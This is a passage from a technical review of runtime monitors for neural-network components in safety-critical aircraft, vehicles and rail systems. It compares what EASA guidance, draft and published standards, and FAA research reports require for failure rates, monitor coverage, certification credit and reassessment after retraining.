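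A simple monitor can also meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which an Airbus A300 stalled several times. One of its monitors treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main flight displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

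Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the rule separately from the program that applies it. The program may be perfect, but the rule is only a model of the outside world and has its own failure rate, which the developer has to add.

For pedestrian and runway detectors, the monitor's rule is usually the main problem. A developer could probably prove that the runway system's approach-cone monitor correctly compares the aircraft's position with the limits, but the monitor caught only 23% of the network's errors on ordinary images because most of the errors occurred inside the limits. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor also followed a fixed rule, and it failed to prevent at least 24% of the crashes at every stage of training. Proving that either monitor follows its rule would not change these figures, and the developer would still have to remeasure coverage after retraining the network.

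The method works better for the industrial robot that must stop whenever its braking distance exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle. That rule covers every dangerous case, whatever the network does. If a simple program applies the rule correctly and the laser and brakes work, the developer can retrain the network without measuring the monitor's coverage again.

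## What do certification authorities and standards ask for?

Under European aviation guidance, developers should estimate how often a machine-learning component fails, but only when the safety assessment has to be quantitative. None of the published standards and guidance discussed below sets a failure rate for the monitor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not accept a monitor inside the machine-learning component as a reason to lower the network's assurance level, while the main road standard allows limited credit. Several texts call for reassessment after a change, but only in general terms.

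### Laws, guidance and drafts

These documents differ in legal force. A law binds everyone it covers. An "acceptable means of compliance" is one way to meet the law that an authority has published, and a developer may propose another. Standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract requires them. Drafts and research reports are not binding, but they often show what an authority will want later.

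Binding law on machine learning is still general. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and developers to declare the accuracy metrics. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but sets no failure rates for them. These requirements take effect for aircraft, cars and trains through each sector's own rules. The United Nations regulation on driverless cars, adopted in June 2026, centres on a safety case.

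### EASA's concept paper

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA can apply the paper to a project through a "certification review item", a document that sets out how the applicant will handle an unusual issue. Applicants therefore have good reason to follow the paper, although it is not an acceptable means of compliance and EASA does not present it as definitive guidance.

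**Network failure rate.** Conventional aviation software has an assurance level instead of a failure rate. But for machine learning, the concept paper states that if the safety assessment has to be quantitative, the developer's performance metrics should give a "conservative estimation" of the probability of each failure mode.

EASA suggests that developers separate the model from the conventional software around it, list the ways the model can fail, and use test results to estimate the probability of each type of failure. They then add a margin in case the model performs worse on new data. Next, they work out how the conventional processing after the model changes these probabilities, look for conditions in which errors cluster, and derive the safety requirements.

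The procedure therefore separates the network's failure probability from that of the processed output, much like the separate reporting recommended earlier. But the processing it describes is meant to improve the network's answers, whereas a monitor rejects them.

EASA expects a system to detect inputs from outside the operational design domain and to stay safe when they occur. It notes that detection can be simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images, for which it suggests an out-of-distribution detector. EASA also expects the developer to identify how each failure mode can be detected. Its safety assessment chapter sets no detection coverage or false-alarm rate for any of these checks.

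When a design relies on duplicate components, EASA wants the developer to check that the supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. This check would have exposed the correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues found.

Assurance levels for airborne systems run from A, the strictest, to E. EASA will at first accept only machine-learning components that contain nothing at level A or B. It also rules out reducing the level of any item inside such a component, so a developer cannot use a monitor in the same component to justify a lower level for the network. Separate machine-learning components in the same system may have different levels.

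For the system as a whole, EASA refers developers to ED-79B/ARP4754B, the usual aviation standard for assigning development assurance levels, "with adaptation". EASA does not explain how much credit a conventional monitor outside the machine-learning component could receive.

Before the system enters service, the developer has to decide which data to record and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. EASA suggests updating the original safety analysis with data from operation to see whether safety margins have shrunk. The safety assessment chapter has no specific rule for retraining. Existing EU law requires approval for changes to a certified aircraft design, which would include a retrained network, but this does not settle whether the developer must measure the monitor's coverage again.

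### Why EASA is cautious about numbers

EASA says it set its limits because it has little experience of applying its guidance in operation, and because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest assurance levels. It also acknowledges that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. The error estimates in its suggested procedure are averages, which the safety analysis has to take into account.

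According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the operational design domain, in addition to good average performance. One approach it suggests is to divide the domain into many small boxes, each covering a narrow range of every parameter, and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each. This quickly becomes difficult, because ten parameters with ten ranges each would give ten billion boxes.

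EASA does not reject numerical estimates. In its existing rules, it acknowledges that failure data for ordinary components are imprecise and requires developers to allow for the uncertainty without compromising safety. It wants the same conservative approach for machine learning.

### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would turn the agency's approach into formal specifications. EASA describes it as a response to the Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is meant to provide a general framework for AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply that framework to each area of aviation. EASA's plan for this work lists rules on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone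 airspace, and all related certification specifications.

When EASA (2026) summarised its work for Asian and Pacific regulators in September, it still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list a second one. NPA 2025-07 therefore gives no binding answer yet to any of the four questions about rates, credit and reassessment.

EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be remote or absent. The monitor is more important in that case, because there may be nobody on board to notice a wrong output.

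EASA also commissioned the MLEAP project to research how developers could meet its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and how robust models are. These topics mainly concern the network and its data, so the project does not fill the gap on monitors.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

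Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been working on a joint machine-learning standard since 2019. They had hoped to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarises Draft 7 of the standard. The standard would cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not keep learning in service. It would allow them in airborne systems up to level C, the same limit as EASA's. For ground equipment such as air traffic control systems, it would go slightly further than EASA by including two assurance levels (AL 3 and SWAL 2) that EASA initially excludes.

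The draft takes a "performance-based approach", in which a model has to meet set thresholds for acceptable error. Once the model is deployed, the draft counts it as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, and treats only its supporting hardware as failing at random. This is closer than EASA's procedure to the traditional approach to software, because EASA would carry the model's failure probability into the safety assessment.

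The two views are compatible if the test result is only a condition for approval. For example, a developer might have to show that a network misses at most 1% of runways, and the safety analysis would then treat the network as qualified software. But a designer would still need the 1% figure to work out how often the monitor will have to act.

The presentation does not mention a separate failure rate for the monitor, or any reduction in the network's assurance level for having a monitor. It also gives no specific rule for retraining between software releases. The draft was still open to change, so the published version could differ on these points.

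### The FAA's research reports

Two 2026 reports show what the FAA is exploring. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June, reviews ways to verify machine learning, including "run-time assurance", which uses a monitor and a fallback during operation. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research into real-time monitoring.

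The more ambitious July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), develops a safety argument for a level A system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Level A is two levels above EASA's initial limit. The argument uses the "Overarching Properties", an alternative to following a fixed list of development steps. The developer has to show that the system's intended behaviour is right, that the system behaves as intended, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. The report gives example requirements for networks whose behaviour is hard to predict, and acknowledges that the method needs further work.

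Both are research reports, so neither requires a failure rate or grants credit for a monitor.

### A worked case: detecting other aircraft

EASA has also worked through an example with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system that uses a camera on the aircraft's nose to look for other aircraft. One version advises the pilot, and another sends its results to a fully autonomous flight control system. The study took place in 2020 and 2021 and creates no expectations about future approvals.

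Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into small tiles. The network processes every tile and outputs boxes around possible aircraft, each with a type and a confidence score. A tracking filter, also conventional software, then links the boxes from successive images into tracks.

**The effect of a warning.** The safety assessment classifies failures by their consequences, which depend on whether anyone receives a warning.

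| Failure | Warning given | No warning, no aircraft on a collision course | No warning, aircraft on a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot version stops working | Minor | Major | Hazardous |
| Pilot version gives wrong guidance | Minor | Major | Hazardous |
| Autonomous version stops working | Minor, or hazardous if an aircraft is on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Autonomous version gives wrong detections | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

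A wrong detection can be catastrophic for the autonomous version even in empty sky, because an aircraft flying close to the ground might dive to avoid another aircraft that isn't there.

The classification makes detection coverage important, though Cima and colleagues give no figure for it. Suppose the usual airliner limits apply, 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor failures and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. If the pilot version stopped working as often as both limits allow, the monitor would have to report about 99% of these failures. Readers could not derive this figure from a shorter list that combined reported and unreported failures.

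The classification also shows how restrictive EASA's initial limits are. Hazardous failures normally require level B and catastrophic ones level A, so even the version that only advises the pilot would be above level C unless the rest of the design justified a lower level. The public report omits the levels EASA and Daedalean assigned.

The network's performance guarantee is a generalisation bound of the kind described earlier. It applies only to inputs from the conditions for which the developer designed and tested the network. It also covers only average performance, so the developer has to check separately for conditions in which the network does much worse.

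Cima and colleagues want the safety analysis to include the probabilities of missed aircraft and false detections. In their own analysis, they assume the network's failure rates are known, but the public version gives no values for them.

Since the guarantee covers only familiar conditions, the system needs an out-of-distribution detector to recognise unfamiliar ones. This monitor could check altitude, speed, location and time of day, or measure the brightness and contrast of the image. Measuring contrast in each part of the image makes sense because a dark helicopter can disappear against a dark hillside even when the whole image looks normal. A more complex detector could learn what normal images look like.

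Automatic correction can hide signs of a bad image from the monitor. If software brightens a very dark image before the monitor checks it, the brightness will look normal, but the details lost in the dark will still be missing.

Cima and colleagues call for a careful analysis of how likely the detector is to miss unfamiliar inputs, but publish no result. The missing figure could matter more than the network's own failure rate. In the worst case, the network is wrong on every unfamiliar input, which gives this limit:

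Residual failure rate ≤ failure rate on familiar inputs + share of unfamiliar inputs × share of those the monitor misses

Suppose the network fails on 0.01% of familiar images, 1% of images are unfamiliar, and the monitor misses 10% of those. The limit is then 0.01% + 1% × 10%, or 0.11%. Most of that comes from the unfamiliar images the monitor misses, so halving the network's failure rate on familiar images would only lower the limit to 0.105%.

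The tracking filter starts a provisional track for each new detection and shows it to the pilot only once later images confirm it. If the network then loses the aircraft for a few images, the filter can estimate the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. These steps reduce both false detections and misses.

The filter helps less when the network misses the same aircraft in consecutive images. Common filtering methods assume errors are uncorrelated, so Cima and colleagues want developers to look for conditions that cause errors to persist, such as types of scenes with too little training data.

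The public report omits the detailed analysis of the filter, the fault tree and the assignment of assurance levels for confidentiality. The missing rates may therefore exist, but outsiders cannot check whether the network, filter and detector together would meet the safety targets.

### Should a monitor lower the network's assurance level?

Developers want certification credit for monitors because networks are hard to certify but can do things that conventional software cannot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of seeing in poor visibility. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, argue that networks will always have some rare faults, and that developers can manage these by pairing networks with monitors simple enough to verify. If the safety case could rest mainly on the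 monitor, developers might also be able to update the network with less recertification.

The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 describes a design for drones in which a complex program controls the drone and a monitor switches to a simple recovery system if the drone gets into danger. If the monitor, switch and recovery system meet strict assurance requirements, the complex program might not have to. EASA does not recognise this standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

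Cima and colleagues oppose using this arrangement as a general substitute for assurance of the network. The recovery system may be the hardest part to build, since an aircraft that stops while taxiing could block a runway. A monitor that must recognise other aircraft may need to be as complex as the network. Switching between systems can also introduce new failures. They therefore assign one high assurance level to the network, filter and out-of-distribution detector together, and do not allow an outside monitor to reduce it.

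They add that even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, not make the network do its job. This objection is weaker where a safe fallback exists, because a detected failure then mainly reduces availability. The argument about complexity is stronger for systems that use cameras. The three runway monitors described earlier together caught only 48% of the network's errors, which would not justify much credit.

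Cima and colleagues accept that the arrangement can work in some cases, and leave possible credit for it to future research. Their approach also depends heavily on a monitor, because the network's guarantee does not hold for unfamiliar inputs that the out-of-distribution detector misses. The detector's miss rate still needs to be measured, even if the detector has a high assurance level.

Bansal and colleagues identify monitors' limited performance as a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the network's outputs, which such designs normally forbid, under conditions they prove are sufficient to preserve safety. This could make monitors more useful, but an assessor would have to check that the conditions hold in the actual system.

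### A monitor that knows every wrong answer

Some networks can have a monitor that catches all their errors. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems can use a table that lists the best manoeuvre for each situation. One such table takes up more than two gigabytes even after heavy reduction, while a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. A network can learn to reproduce the table in much less space, but it makes some mistakes.

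Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare the network's answer with the original table for every entry and store the correct answer wherever the two differ. In flight, the system first looks up the situation in this table of corrections and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of entries. The complete system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

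The combination is correct for every entry in the original table, so those entries have no missed-failure rate to estimate. A retrained network would make different mistakes and need a new table of corrections, but a computer could generate it by repeating the comparison.

The guarantee covers only the listed situations, not the values between them. The tests also used simplified systems, and the tables for the full collision-avoidance systems can be up to 10,000 times larger. Most importantly, the method needs a complete list of correct answers, which nobody can write for camera images.

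### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian against the low sun. Under the standard, developers decide how much risk is acceptable and set targets for showing that the vehicle's function meets that level, such as a certain number of kilometres without a dangerous event. The standard sets no separate failure rate for a network or monitor, and it has no integrity levels that a monitor could lower. Developers have to evaluate changes and keep watching for new risks after release.

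ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle and provides evidence that the component meets them. Monitoring during operation is one possible safety measure. The document sets no general failure rate for the AI component or its monitor. It also covers reassessment when the system or its environment changes.

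ISO 26262 offers a possible form of credit called "decomposition". A developer can divide a requirement at the strictest level, ASIL D, between two independent parts and give each a lower level. The developer can even build one part under ordinary quality management if the other meets ASIL D. But each part must be able to satisfy the original safety requirement on its own, so a monitor that misses half of the pedestrians the network overlooks would not qualify.

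UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. It lists topics the developer must address but sets no pass mark for the network or monitor. The developer must choose indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true in service. For example, a developer who claims 90% detection coverage could track that figure, although the standard does not specifically require it. After a change, the developer must work out which parts of the safety case it affects.

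### General and railway standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. EN 50128, the 2011 European standard for railway software, contains a similar recommendation. Neither recommendation covers how to assess a neural network that detects obstacles on the track.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, divides AI in safety systems into three categories: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also describes designs in which a simpler function keeps the AI within safe limits. As a technical report, it contains no requirements.

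Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and examples, but the committees were still drafting it in 2025. The German standards body DIN (2025) has published DIN SPEC 91527, a voluntary specification on goals, methods and metrics for monitoring AI during operation. It covers loss of performance from causes other than attacks.

### The four answers compared

| Document | Status | Failure rate for the network? | Failure rate for the monitor? | Credit for the monitor? | Reassessment after retraining? |
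|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, not an acceptable means of compliance | Yes, if the safety assessment is quantitative | None set in the safety assessment chapter | Not inside the machine-learning component | No specific rule in the safety assessment chapter |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Nothing binding yet | Nothing binding yet | Nothing binding yet | Nothing binding yet |
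| ED-324/ARP6983, summary of Draft 7 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Performance thresholds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FAA reports of June and July 2026 | Research | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| CoDANN II | Research | Assumed known, values not public | Recommended for the out-of-distribution detector, no value given | No | Not covered in the safety assessment |
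| ISO 21448 | Published standard, 2022 | No, targets apply to the vehicle's function | No | Has no integrity levels | Yes, for changes in general |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification, 2024 | No general rate | No general rate | Possible through ISO 26262 | Yes, for changes in general |
| UL 4600 | Published standard, third edition 2023 | Developer chooses the measures | Developer chooses the measures | Developer argues for it in the safety case | Yes, for affected parts of the safety case |
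| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published technical report, 2024 | No requirement | No requirement | Describes designs but grants no credit | No requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Still being drafted in 2025 | No final text in 2025 | No final text in 2025 | No final text in 2025 | No final text in 2025 |
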